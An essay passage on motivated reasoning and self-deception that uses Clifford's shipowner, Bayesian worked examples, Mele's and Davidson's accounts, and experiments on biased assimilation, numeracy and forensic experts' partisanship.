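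That is a fair description of much ordinary thinking. But as a commenter replied, a conclusion that the thinker sometimes rejects after exploring the arguments was never the bottom line, because the thinking had not finished. What matters is whether the later check could overturn the first answer. Another commenter described a hard decision in which they picked an option more or less at random and spent hours imagining how they would defend it to family and colleagues. It proved too difficult to defend. They tried the other option, found it easier, and switched. (They also noticed that imagining their family's objections pulled them towards the choice that felt least shameful, which was not necessarily the best one.)

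Clifford's shipowner falls between the arguer and the inquirer. On Kunda's account, he would have given up his belief if he could not justify it, so the state of the ship has some influence on what he concludes. Suppose he calls every sound ship sound and admits that a ship is unsound only if it is visibly leaking, and that one in five unsound ships visibly leaks. He then calls 80% of unsound ships sound. His verdict of "sound" has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, which would raise a 50% probability that the ship is sound to about 56%. His check can overturn his first answer, but too rarely to be of much use.

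### Five reports out of ten

Selective search does most harm when the evidence it turns up is good. Suppose the owner starts at even odds and that ten surveyors have independently reported on his ship. Each surveyor is right two times in three, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 2 for whichever answer it supports. Four say the ship is sound and six say it is not. The full set gives

2⁴ / 2⁶ = 1/4,

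which is odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the ship is sound.

The owner finds all four favourable reports but only one of the others. He multiplies correctly and gets

2⁴ / 2¹ = 8,

or 89%. He has weighed each of his five reports exactly as he should, and going over them again would give him the same answer. His error is to treat them as a fair sample of the ten.

He could correct his answer without reading the other five if he knew enough about his search. If he knows that there are ten reports and that he always finds the favourable ones, the missing five must all be unfavourable, and his answer should return to 20%. If he finds nine in ten of the favourable reports and one in six of the unfavourable ones, each missing report has a likelihood ratio of about 0.58, and his answer should be about 35%. In practice he is unlikely to know any of these numbers, and he may not even know that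 he has missed any reports.

Reading more will not help if he keeps choosing reports the same way. Suppose there are hundreds of reports, evenly divided, so he should stay at 50%. He reads two favourable reports for every unfavourable one, which is roughly the average preference that Hart and colleagues found. After six reports, four for and two against, he is 80% sure that the ship is sound. After twelve, eight for and four against, he is 94% sure. Doing more research has made him more confident, and he would probably mention it if anyone questioned him.

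### How a wish could steer attention

The experiments show that people choose and remember evidence selectively, but not how a wish causes this. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and artificial intelligence, proposes an explanation in *Valence & Beliefs*.

He first gives a reason why wishful thinking is not far worse than it is. On his account, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next and corrects its model of the world when a prediction is wrong. Wanting something to be true has no direct effect on this process, so somebody who opens an empty wallet learns that it is empty, however much they hoped to find cash.

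A separate system decides what to do, and it learns from reward. Byrnes uses "valence" for the brain's running judgment of whether a thought is appealing. The brain tends to continue an appealing thought, and to drop an unappealing one and try another. This system controls attention as well as movement, so it helps choose the evidence the first system learns from.

Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They cannot just decide to believe it, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the first fifty, and avoid thinking about how they chose them. The system that learns from evidence will then form the belief from those stories, and the person will hold it sincerely.

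People rarely plan to avoid evidence against their beliefs, and on one theory they don't have to. They have learned from experience that thinking seriously about a good argument against a belief may make them doubt it. If the doubt would be unpleasant, the thought of engaging with the argument becomes unpleasant too, and they turn to something else. A wish can therefore change a belief by changing which evidence a person considers, without affecting how they reason from it.

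Byrnes also describes "one possible way" this might work from moment to moment. A person trying to open a coconut keeps the image of an open coconut in mind while looking for a method. The image is appealing, which makes the search appealing, so the person keeps looking. An engineer looking for flaws in a design has to keep in mind the thought that the design will fail. That makes the search unpleasant, so the engineer is likely to stop at the first excuse.

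This would help answer Ditto and Lopez's objection that Kunda's reasoners seem to need to know in advance where each line of reasoning leads. On Byrnes's account, they need only a vague expectation that a line of thought will be unpleasant, which they could have long before they know the argument. The shipowner, for example, can lose interest in the repair records without working out what they imply.

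Anxiety is a problem for the theory. A parent whose child is late home may imagine one disaster after another, although none of these thoughts is appealing. Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample to his rule about brainstorming and suggests that anxiety captures attention involuntarily, as an itch does. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it can then explain both avoiding an unpleasant thought (by valence) and dwelling on it (by involuntary attention).

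Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, offers a similar explanation in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so if the visual part of the brain learned from reward, it would learn not to see lions, and the person would be eaten. Alexander therefore supposes that perception doesn't learn from reward, while the parts of the brain that choose actions do. But some actions gather information. A person who glimpses a yellowish shape has to turn their head to see whether it is a lion, and a person who fears they are behind on their taxes has to open the budgeting program. Those actions can become unpleasant, and people may learn to avoid them.

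Alexander and Byrnes largely agree up to this point. Alexander then speculates, as he acknowledges, that the brain handles unfamiliar subjects such as taxes and politics partly with machinery that learns from reward. If so, reward could affect both whether a person looks at a fact and how much it changes their mind. Byrnes's attention mechanism does not require this, but he also describes a second way feelings affect beliefs, in which people use their general liking or disliking of something as a clue to its other qualities.

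Neither essay reports an experiment on its mechanism. Hyland and Albarracin (2025) model a related idea mathematically in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*. Their simulated reasoner weighs how useful a belief would be against the cost of moving away from its present beliefs, and it can show confirmation bias and drift towards extreme views. Their mechanism differs from Byrnes's because the usefulness of a belief directly affects how the reasoner updates. If several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a simulation that produces it is weak evidence for any one of them.

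Zimmermann's results fit Byrnes's account fairly well. Students updated properly on bad news when they received it, but its influence faded later, along with their memory of the whole test. The experiment on hidden states described earlier fits less well. Participants did not choose which events to see, yet in the best-fitting model they gave extra weight to events that favoured the better-paying state. Alexander's version directly allows for this extra weight. Byrnes could reply that people still choose what to notice in the evidence they are shown. An experiment that controlled what evidence participants saw and tracked their eyes might show whether he is right.

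## Whether self-deception requires knowing the truth

On Byrnes's account, the shipowner may never find out what he is avoiding. Clifford's phrase "knowingly and willingly" makes him sound more like a man lying to himself, which would require him to know the truth. If he did know it, somewhere in his mind, a good enough test might reveal that knowledge, but neither he nor anyone else could find knowledge he never had.

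### Two paradoxes

A person who lies to someone else normally knows the truth and misleads the other person on purpose. In *Real Self-Deception* (1998), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two puzzles that arise when the liar and the victim are the same person.

The static puzzle is about what the self-deceiver believes. As the liar, the shipowner believes that his ship is unsound, but as the victim he believes that it is sound. He has to believe both at once, which seems impossible.

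The dynamic puzzle is how he deceives himself. To mislead himself on purpose he needs a plan, but a plan to mislead somebody usually fails if that person knows about it. An owner who decides to think only about safe voyages until he feels convinced will know why he feels convinced.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible. The rest disagree about how closely it resembles lying.

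### Dividing the mind

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, kept most of it. In a passage that Encyclopedia.com's *Self-Deception* quotes, he said the self-deceiver must have evidence that leads him to think the unwelcome claim is more likely true than false, and that this belief must also drive him to acquire the opposite one. As Mele reports the reasoning, nobody would have a motive to mistreat evidence that did not look threatening. The self-deceiver therefore has to keep the unwelcome belief, because his effort to escape it depends on it.

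Davidson explained how the two beliefs could coexist by distinguishing between believing contradictory things and believing a contradiction. A person might believe that a ship is sound and also believe that it is unsound if he never put the two together, though hardly anyone could believe that it is both. Something like this happens innocently when a man who knows that the shops close on Mondays plans to go shopping on Monday. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains that Davidson considered the self-deceiver's mind "not wholly integrated", but denied that it contained a second agent doing the deceiving.

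The shopper corrects himself as soon as somebody mentions what day it is, but the shipowner's two beliefs have to stay apart even when people mention the repairs. The unwelcome belief also has to influence his thinking without his noticing it. The philosopher John Heil objected that Davidson's picture becomes implausible once someone spells out the metaphor of division, and that other models explain irrationality without it. Miguel Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson against both objections.

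Self-deception is easier to understand when it happens over time. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who tries to trick himself by writing in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing that he was not. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it because he has forgotten the trick. He never holds both beliefs at once. Mele accepts that Ike deceives himself intentionally, but points out that his case is very unlike ordinary ones. The shipowner, for example, does not plant false evidence and wait to forget that he did so.

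Some intentionalists, who think that self-deception is normally intentional, require less of the self-deceiver than Davidson did. José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person need only intend to acquire a certain belief, and may have no opinion yet about whether it is true. This removes the static puzzle. The dynamic puzzle mostly remains, because people would have trouble believing something they knew they had adopted for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Most intentionalists therefore still place the intention outside the person's awareness, either in the past or in another part of the mind.

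### Mele's account

On Mele's account, self-deception requires neither an intention to deceive oneself nor a hidden belief in the truth. He notes that "deceive" can mean causing someone to believe something false. He once told his son that some keys were on a desk, wrongly believing it himself. In this sense he deceived his son without meaning to or knowing the truth.

He then gives four conditions for entering self-deception by acquiring a belief, *p*. They are jointly sufficient, which means that anyone who meets all four is self-deceived, though a person might also be self-deceived without meeting them all:

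1. The belief that *p* is false.
2. The person treats data that bear on whether *p* is true, or at least seem to, "in a motivationally biased way".
3. This biased treatment is a "nondeviant" cause of the person's coming to believe *p*.
4. The data that the person has at the time provide "greater warrant" for not-*p* than for *p*.

The word "nondeviant" excludes flukes. Suppose the owner went looking for a surveyor who would reassure him, slipped on the quay, and woke from a concussion believing that his ship was sound. His biased search would have caused the belief, but not in the relevant way.

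Mele's example of Sam shows how someone can keep a belief by similar means. Sam has long had good reason to think that his wife, Sally, would never have an affair. Now she often comes home late, and a friend has seen her at a theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam may reason that a woman having an affair would hide it, so meeting Jones in public shows Sally is not having one. He is wrong, but he never has to conclude that Sally is unfaithful and then talk himself out of it.

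Some of what a self-deceiver does may still be deliberate. Mele describes Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing, and turns her mind away from the times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She does both on purpose, because she enjoys the photographs and the memories hurt. Eventually she believes, falsely, that she was the person he loved most, but she never tried to make herself believe it.

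This suggests that Clifford's "knowingly and willingly" could mean that the shipowner knowingly turned away from his doubts, without knowing what he would have concluded if he had pursued them. A man who thinks there is a 30% chance that his ship is rotten has enough reason to feel uneasy and change the subject. But he does not meet Davidson's requirement, because he does not think the ship is more likely rotten than not.

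He does seem to meet Mele's conditions, provided the ship was unsound. If it was sound, he was not self-deceived in believing so, however badly he reasoned, although Clifford would have blamed him just as much. The fourth condition is harder to apply. The owner who found only five of the ten surveyors' reports, for example, had evidence that supported his belief. Mele would still be willing to call him self-deceived, because he doesn't treat the fourth condition as necessary. A biased search can leave someone with evidence that supports a false belief.

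### Why a wish biases some beliefs and not others

Intentionalists reply that wishes often fail to bias people, and that Mele cannot explain why. Mele discusses a version of this objection using the example of Don, an academic whose paper was rejected. Don wants to believe that the referees were wrong, and deceives himself into believing it. Before submitting the paper, he may have wanted just as much to believe that it was finished, with evidence that was at least as good, yet he kept revising it for another week. An intentionalist can say that Don decided to deceive himself about the referees but not about whether the paper was finished.

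Mele answers that something must have led Don to decide differently, and that it might explain the bias without any decision. Perhaps Don was afraid of submitting a bad paper, but had little to lose by wrongly blaming the referees. More generally, Mele thinks that people demand more evidence for a belief when they would suffer from holding it wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a particular chocolate and needs a lot of evidence before he believes that exploited farmers produce it. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he might love it just as much but accept the bad news more readily, because he could lose his credibility by being wrong.

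Bermúdez objects that two people could face the same costs and only one of them might deceive himself. That is true, but intentionalists would also have to explain why only one of the two formed the intention to deceive himself, or why it worked for only one of them. Neither side can yet predict who will deceive themselves, so the objection doesn't give intentionalists much of an advantage.

### A loyal parent and a jealous husband

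Suppose a mother sincerely insists that her son did not steal from a neighbour. But she no longer leaves her purse in the kitchen, and she finds a reason to go out whenever the neighbour calls. On Davidson's view, her behaviour shows that she believes her son probably did it. On Mele's view, she may believe that he is innocent but also think there is a real chance that she is wrong. In 2012 Mele added two conditions to his list, one of which is that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance that the unwelcome claim is true.

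Moving the purse is weaker evidence for Davidson's view than it seems. If the purse holds £60 and she would pay £1 to avoid the trouble of moving it, moving it makes sense whenever she thinks the chance of theft is above 1 in 60. She could be 90% sure that her son is innocent and still take it upstairs. Evidence that she secretly believes he is guilty would have to be an action that makes sense only if he is more likely guilty than not, such as accepting an even bet that he did it, but few parents would take that bet whatever they believed.

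Some philosophers think the mother does not believe her son is innocent, but only believes that she does. This would explain why she defends him sincerely but acts as though he were guilty. Critics reply that she would then be deceived only about her own mind, not about the theft.

The jealous husband is a harder case for everyone. He comes to believe on scant evidence that his wife is having an affair, though he very much wants it to be false. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception. An intentionalist can say that he intended to acquire the belief, but must then explain why anyone would. Dana Nelkin suggests that a person can want to believe something without wanting it to be true. Someone might want to believe that they left the stove on, because then they will go back and check. The husband might similarly want to believe in the affair because he will then stay watchful.

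Mele can explain the husband in the same way as Josh. Suppose he thinks that trusting an unfaithful wife would be nine times as bad as suspecting a faithful one. If the probability of an affair is *q*, the expected cost of trusting her is 9*q* and the expected cost of suspecting her is 1 − *q*. Suspicion costs less whenever

9*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/10.

At a probability of 15%, he has some reason to be on his guard but no reason to believe she is unfaithful. If he believes it, he is making the opposite mistake to the shipowner who recorded his ship as "sound" when the odds were only 2 to 1.

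This explanation is neat, but it could account for almost any belief unless someone can measure people's fears separately from their beliefs. If Sam trusts his wife, he must have dreaded suspecting her wrongly, and if the other husband doesn't trust his, he must have dreaded looking a fool. The jealous husband's case still shows a gap in Bacon's advice to distrust whatever the mind dwells on with satisfaction. His belief gives him no satisfaction, so the advice would not lead him to question it.

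### Experiments on hidden beliefs

Psychologists have tried to show directly that people can hold a true belief without being aware of it. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, set out four criteria for self-deception: a person holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware. They then played people recordings of voices and asked whether each voice was their own. Some people failed to recognise their own voice, yet showed physical reactions, such as changes in skin conductance, that usually accompany recognising it.

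To test for a motive, Gur and Sackeim compared people who had experienced failure with people who had experienced success. The failure group more often did not recognise their own voices, while the success group made more mistakes about other people's. This fits the idea that people who feel bad about themselves would rather not hear themselves.

Mele accepts that the listeners' bodies reacted but doubts that this shows a belief. Hearing one's own voice may set off a reaction without producing even an unconscious belief about whose voice it is. He also cites a 1983 study by Douglas and Gibbins, who found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances. A listener might react because the voice is familiar, not because some part of them has identified it as their own. Douglas and Gibbins's *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985) repeated that the original results do not require self-deception.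 Sackeim later granted that it was unclear whether the bodily reactions showed belief. The experiment may still show that motives affect recognition, but it does not show that anyone held two contradictory beliefs.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 students hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear, before and after exercise. Between the trials, they told some students that people who tolerate the cold better after exercise tend to live longer, and told others the opposite. Each group's tolerance shifted in the direction it had heard was healthy. Since the groups shifted in opposite directions, neither exercise nor getting used to the water can explain the result.

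Keeping an arm in cold water could produce a more encouraging result, but it could not improve the students' hearts. Most of the students denied having tried to produce such a result. Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of those who denied it believed their denial, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried.

Mele accepts the shift and is willing to grant that the denials were sincere. He rejects the extra belief because the students' wish for a healthy heart, and their belief that a certain result would be a good sign, are enough to explain what they did. People can act on a motive without believing, at any level, that they are doing so. Mele imagines a woman who goes to law school to win her parents' love but sincerely thinks she just wants to be a lawyer. The students also had an innocent reason to trust their own denials, since most people think they can't control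 their tolerance for pain.

His rereading seems right, but it shows only that the students could have behaved as they did without a hidden belief, not that they had none. An experiment that settled this would be hard to design. Some of the students may also just have been embarrassed to admit that they had tried. Mele ended his paper by challenging his opponents to produce one convincing case of a self-deceiver who believes both things at once.

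Zimmermann's memory experiment comes closer in one respect. More students recalled their bad news when the reward was larger, so many of them probably still had the information. But a student can have a fact stored in memory without believing what it implies. If she has not thought about her test for a month, she may have no current belief about her rank, though she can work one out when offered enough money.

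### What there is to detect

If Davidson is right about the shipowner, someone could in principle uncover his hidden belief. It might show in his pulse when he hears the ship's name, or in his refusal to let his own children sail on it. A clever question might lead him to connect his two beliefs, as the shopper does when somebody mentions that it is Monday.

If Mele is right, there may be no such belief to uncover. An honest and thorough search of the owner's mind would find the safe voyages, his trust in the builders, and perhaps some remaining doubt. That doubt would be only weak evidence of self-deception, because an owner who had weighed the evidence fairly would probably have some too. The other condition Mele added in 2012 makes the search look even less promising. It requires that the belief come from "reflective, critical reasoning" which the person wrongly takes to be properly directed,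 so he can examine his reasoning and still approve of it.

A few weeks later, Don rereads the paper and the referees' comments more impartially and sees that the rejection was justified. He realizes this by finding the flaws in his paper, not by discovering that he had secretly agreed with the referees all along.

This affects how far people are to blame. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that if self-deceivers rarely know when a bias is affecting them, they can't control it, and we shouldn't assume they are responsible for the result. Others reply that people often know their desires might bias them, even if they can't see it happening. The shipowner knew that an overhaul would be expensive, so he could have realised that he was a poor judge of whether to pay for one without detecting any bias in his reasoning.

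### Why people deceive themselves

If self-deception leads people to trust rotten ships, it is odd that evolution has not removed it. The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers offered an explanation in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Liars can give themselves away through nervous signs like shifty eyes or a croaky voice, and lying takes mental effort. People who believe their own story avoid both problems, and others may be more forgiving if the story turns out to be false. On this theory, people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, just as a shipowner who sincerely believes in his ship will find it easier to sell tickets.

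Trivers had made a similar evolutionary argument in the 1980s using Gur and Sackeim's definition of self-deception, but Mele points out that the definition fits the argument badly. If a hidden true belief can make a person's skin react, it could also make his voice croak and give him away. A self-deceiver without the hidden true belief would be more convincing, so the evolutionary argument works better with Mele's account than with Gur and Sackeim's.

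In a 2014 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lamba and Nityananda asked university students to predict their own grades on the next assignment and those of the others in their tutorial group. Students who overrated themselves also tended to be overrated by the others, as the theory predicts. But bad luck could also produce this pattern. If a student usually gets 70, she and her classmates may all sensibly predict 70. If she then has a bad week and gets 58, she will seem to have overrated herself by 12 points and fooled her classmates by the same amount.

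Other evidence is less favourable to the idea that self-deception helps people deceive others. Critics cite data suggesting that people rate high self-deceivers as less trustworthy than low ones. People are also poor at spotting lies, so a liar may gain little from believing his own. And self-deceivers often fail to fool anyone else.

John Wentworth, who writes on LessWrong, develops that last point in *Why Motivated Reasoning?*. In one example, he is playing the computer game Civilization at ten in the evening and knows he should go to bed. He tells himself that this turn is not a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter, though there is nobody there to persuade. People also make excuses that harm them socially, when an apology would plainly serve them better. Wentworth agrees that the theory fits some examples, such as convincing yourself that you had a good reason to be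 two hours late so that you can argue the point with your partner. But he objects that nobody who started from the theory would have predicted the other examples.

He suggests instead that motivated reasoning is a fault that evolution has not had time to fix. People have an old, short-sighted planning system and a much newer one that looks further ahead. The old system tries out thoughts until the new system accepts one as a reason to continue the game.

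The game is not an ideal example of self-deception, because Wentworth may not believe anything false. The turn may be a bad place to stop, and he knows all along that he should be in bed. Von Hippel and Trivers could also reply that a habit that evolved for use on other people might persist when nobody else is there. Wentworth anticipates this reply and considers it an after-the-fact story. His objection seems fair unless the theory can predict when the habit should appear without an audience.

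Byrnes replied to Wentworth that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation because it is what happens by default, just as humans are unable to fly by default. In his view, a brain that plans by looking for appealing thoughts will learn to avoid unpleasant ones, and there may be no simple way to build a brain that keeps the benefit of planning this way without the motivated reasoning. He also questioned Wentworth's assumption that motivated reasoning is recent and mainly human, since it is hard to tell whether a dog or a mouse engages in it. Some philosophers likewise regard self-deception as a by-product of other mental abilities, though one that may sometimes have been useful.

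Von Hippel and Trivers would expect people to deceive themselves more when they have somebody to convince. Debaters tend to come to believe the side assigned to them, which counts in their favour, but Byrnes could expect this too. A person who has to win an argument will find thoughts that help them win more appealing, whether or not evolution designed people to be persuasive.

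## Telling motivated reasoning apart from honest disagreement

Clifford tells his readers that the shipowner wants his ship to be sound, but in real cases the motive is less clear. Imagine a second owner who has run old ships for thirty years without losing one. He believes the surveyor who passes his latest purchase, but when another surveyor condemns it, he suspects that the man was careless or has a friend in the repair business. He behaves just like Clifford's shipowner, but his experience gives him a reason to expect old ships to be sound, and he might read both reports the same way if he had no money in the ship.

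Critics object to much of the research on motivated reasoning because people who start with different priors, or who trust different sources, can read the same evidence differently even when they want only the truth.

### The death penalty experiment

Kelly's defence of uneven scrutiny concerned an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not.

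The students rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that did not. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. Supporters reported that their views had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported that theirs had moved 1.7 points further against it.

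The ratings can be explained without any wish. Suppose two readers agree that half of all studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer nine times in ten, and that a flawed one does no better than a coin toss. One reader starts out 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and the other 20% sure. A study then reports that it does. The first reader thinks a sound study had a 74% chance of giving that result (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a flawed one 50%, so the chance that this study is sound is

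0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) = 60%.

For the second reader, a sound study had only a 26% chance of giving that result, so the probability that the study is sound is 0.26/0.76, or 34%. The first reader now thinks the study is probably sound and the second thinks it is probably flawed, though neither prefers one answer to the other.

Both readers also move in the same direction. The result was 70% likely if the death penalty deters murder and 30% likely if it does not, whichever reader does the sum. The first goes from 80% to 90%, and the second from 20% to 37%. A second study with the opposite result would put them both back where they started. So honest readers can disagree about the quality of a study, but in this simple case mixed evidence doesn't drive them apart. (It could if they disagreed enough about a source. Somebody who thinks a newspaper is wrong more often than right should believe its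 claims less after reading them.)

It therefore matters whether the students actually moved apart. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people and got very similar ratings, along with self-reported shifts of 2.6 and 3.1 points. But in several earlier replications, researchers measured people's attitudes before and after instead of asking them how far they had moved, and none found the two sides moving apart overall. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that some people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

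Guess and Coppock think the original design had a more basic fault. Every student read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they received. The 1979 results hint at the same pattern. After reading only a summary of each study's findings, both sides reported moving towards those findings, even unwelcome ones. The sides diverged once they had read the methods and criticisms, which gave them details they could scrutinize unevenly.

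### Changing the news changes more than its appeal

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) generalize the objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Most experiments on politically motivated reasoning use one of two designs. In "outcome switching", everyone reads about the same research methods, but some people learn that the study reached a conclusion their side likes and others learn that it reached the opposite. In "party cues", everyone reads the same claim, but the experimenters attribute it to a friendly politician or a hostile one.

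Researchers intend these designs to change only how welcome the information is. But changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits what people already believe, and changing the politician may change how much trust is warranted. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the experimenter changes how welcome the information is and how believable it is at the same time. Ditto and Lopez's saliva test has the same weakness.

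Defenders of the older research can reply that wishes may have shaped the priors. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people partly choose which sources to trust, so their existing beliefs are not a neutral baseline. Someone who has read only newspapers they agree with for twenty years might update perfectly from a prior that their wishes helped produce. This reply seems right, but a half-hour experiment can't detect that influence.

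### Whether better reasoners are more biased

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people misread evidence by building clever defences, so careful thinkers might do it more often than others. If carelessness were the cause, careful thinkers should do it less often.

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, gave 1,750 American adults a three-question test of reflective thinking. Some then heard that people who accept climate change do better on the test, and others heard that sceptics do. Participants tended to think the test more valid when they had heard that their own side did better on it, and this tendency was strongest among those who had scored highest. Kahan thinks such reasoning can serve a person's interests, because one voter's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but could lose that voter the trust of friends.

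In a better-known experiment, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested 1,111 Americans (*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, 2017). Some of them saw results for a skin cream. Among people who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but someone who focuses on the 223 can easily conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers interpreted the results correctly more often.

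Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. Their answers now depended on their politics. Less numerate people were about 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their political side than when it favoured the other. Among highly numerate people, the gap was about 45 points.

Even if this result is reliable, expectation alone could produce it, without any wish for a particular answer. A numerate person who glances at the table and sees the answer they expected has little reason to do the division, while a surprising answer would prompt them to check.

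Later studies have mostly failed to find the extra bias among numerate people. In a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021), numerate people were not clearly more polarised. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American probability sample. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024) ran two British studies, with 556 and 1,198 people. Each person judged two invented data sets, one showing that stricter regulation had cut carbon emissions and one showing that it had increased them. People's attitudes towards regulation predicted how they read the data, but no more strongly among numerate people. Numerate people were better at seeing that the two data sets pointed in opposite directions.

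*Susceptibility to poor arguments* (Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen, 2024) reviews other studies in which careful thinking increased motivated reasoning, reduced it or made no difference. In the paper's own study, 1,325 Finns rated fallacious arguments about subjects such as euthanasia and nuclear power. Those who understood scientific methods better tended to find the arguments less convincing (a correlation of −0.39). Good reasoning evidently protects people from some mistakes. There is no longer much reason to think that it generally increases the influence of people's wishes on their beliefs, but it would be unwise to rely on it to prevent that influence.

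### Attempts to isolate the wish

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment in which prior beliefs should make no difference. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), about a thousand Americans answered factual questions on political subjects such as crime and immigration. Each gave a median guess, one they thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying the true figure was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, and participants had to judge which source had sent it.

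Suppose the message says "higher". The truthful source would send it if the figure was above the participant's guess, and the lying source would send it if the figure was below. The participant gave each a 50% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message is no evidence about its source, whatever the participant believes about crime. Yet people rated messages that favoured their party about 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that favoured the other side. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, a more recent experiment on how preferences affect learning, notes that Thaler's participants also placed too much trust in messages that flattered their own performance.

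Thaler's design depends on the guess being a true median. Someone might privately think there is a 54.5% chance that the truth is more favorable to their party than their guess. Even with no bias, they should then give a message that favors their party a 54.5% chance of being true and one that goes against it a 45.5% chance, a gap of 9 points. For this to explain the result, most people would have to shade their guesses against their own party. That seems unlikely, but the shading would not have to be large.

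In *Of Preferences and Priors* (2024), Celniker and Ditto asked people separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of an invented study. Only some of them knew the study's results. Hutmacher and colleagues report that prior beliefs and preferences each contributed to biased judgments. Measuring the two separately helps, but a questionnaire can't fully separate them, since people may support a policy because they think it works, or think it works because they support it.

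Comparing people who know a study's results with people who don't is also an imperfect test for motivated reasoning. Jettinghoff (2025) points out in the doctoral dissertation *Believe What You Will* that a surprising result can be a reason to suspect an unreported mistake. A reader who thinks worse of the methods after seeing the result may be making a reasonable inference.

Jettinghoff therefore looked for an error that prior knowledge would not excuse. A strong prior can justify doubting a good study that disagrees with it, but it is harder to see how it could justify treating bad evidence as good. In the first of four studies, 445 Americans read about a proposed ban on concealed handguns. Some read a doctor's account of one shooting in a shop, and others read an economist's comparison of several hundred cities. Half of each group read a version that supported the ban, and the rest read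 one that counted against it. Readers then said whether, regardless of their own position, a logical truth-seeker would count the information as evidence. When it suited their attitudes to guns, 94% said yes, compared with 75% when it did not. The effect appeared for both the doctor's story and the economist's study.

Oddly, 79% of those who read the story counted it as evidence, nearly as many as the 88% who accepted the economist's study. In the second study, 336 people each judged a study, an anecdote, an opinion poll and a pastor's opinion. Seeing these together made people much stricter about the weaker ones, but they still counted an item as evidence more often when it suited them (49%) than when it didn't (18%). In two further studies on taxing the wealthy, the figures were 34% and 17% among 651 people, and 46% and 32% among 609.

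Jettinghoff found that people who called an anecdote evidence rated its quality at 2.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, close to the 2.4 that people gave to studies they accepted and far above the 0.4 from those who said the anecdote was not evidence. These ratings weaken the defense that the participants were technically correct to say yes because an anecdote is a tiny piece of evidence.

The results still don't fully support the argument. People dismissed unwelcome studies more readily than they promoted welcome anecdotes, and in the fourth study the effect was statistically significant for the poll and the pastor but not for the anecdote. More seriously, whether an item was welcome depended on the participant's existing attitudes, so wishes were confounded with beliefs here too. Someone who honestly thinks that gun bans save lives may regard a doctor's story supporting that view as typical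 and an opposing story as a freak event, and a typical case is better evidence. Jettinghoff sees no Bayesian excuse for promoting the anecdote, but this reasoning might excuse some of it.

### Assigning the stake at random

Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree a successful test has to manipulate which answer participants want. This is difficult with politics, because researchers can't randomly assign half the participants to be conservatives. It is easier when the stake is a job. If a coin toss decides who wants which answer, the two groups should start with the same priors on average.

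In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard measures of risk, and those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The gap was larger on the measure that requires more judgment than on the one that mostly involves counting facts in the record. On the measure requiring more judgment, it exceeded half a standard deviation for most of the files.

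Different priors can't plausibly explain this. But some of the experts may have adjusted their scores to please a client without believing those scores were right, and dealing with a lawyer from one side may have influenced what the experts looked for.

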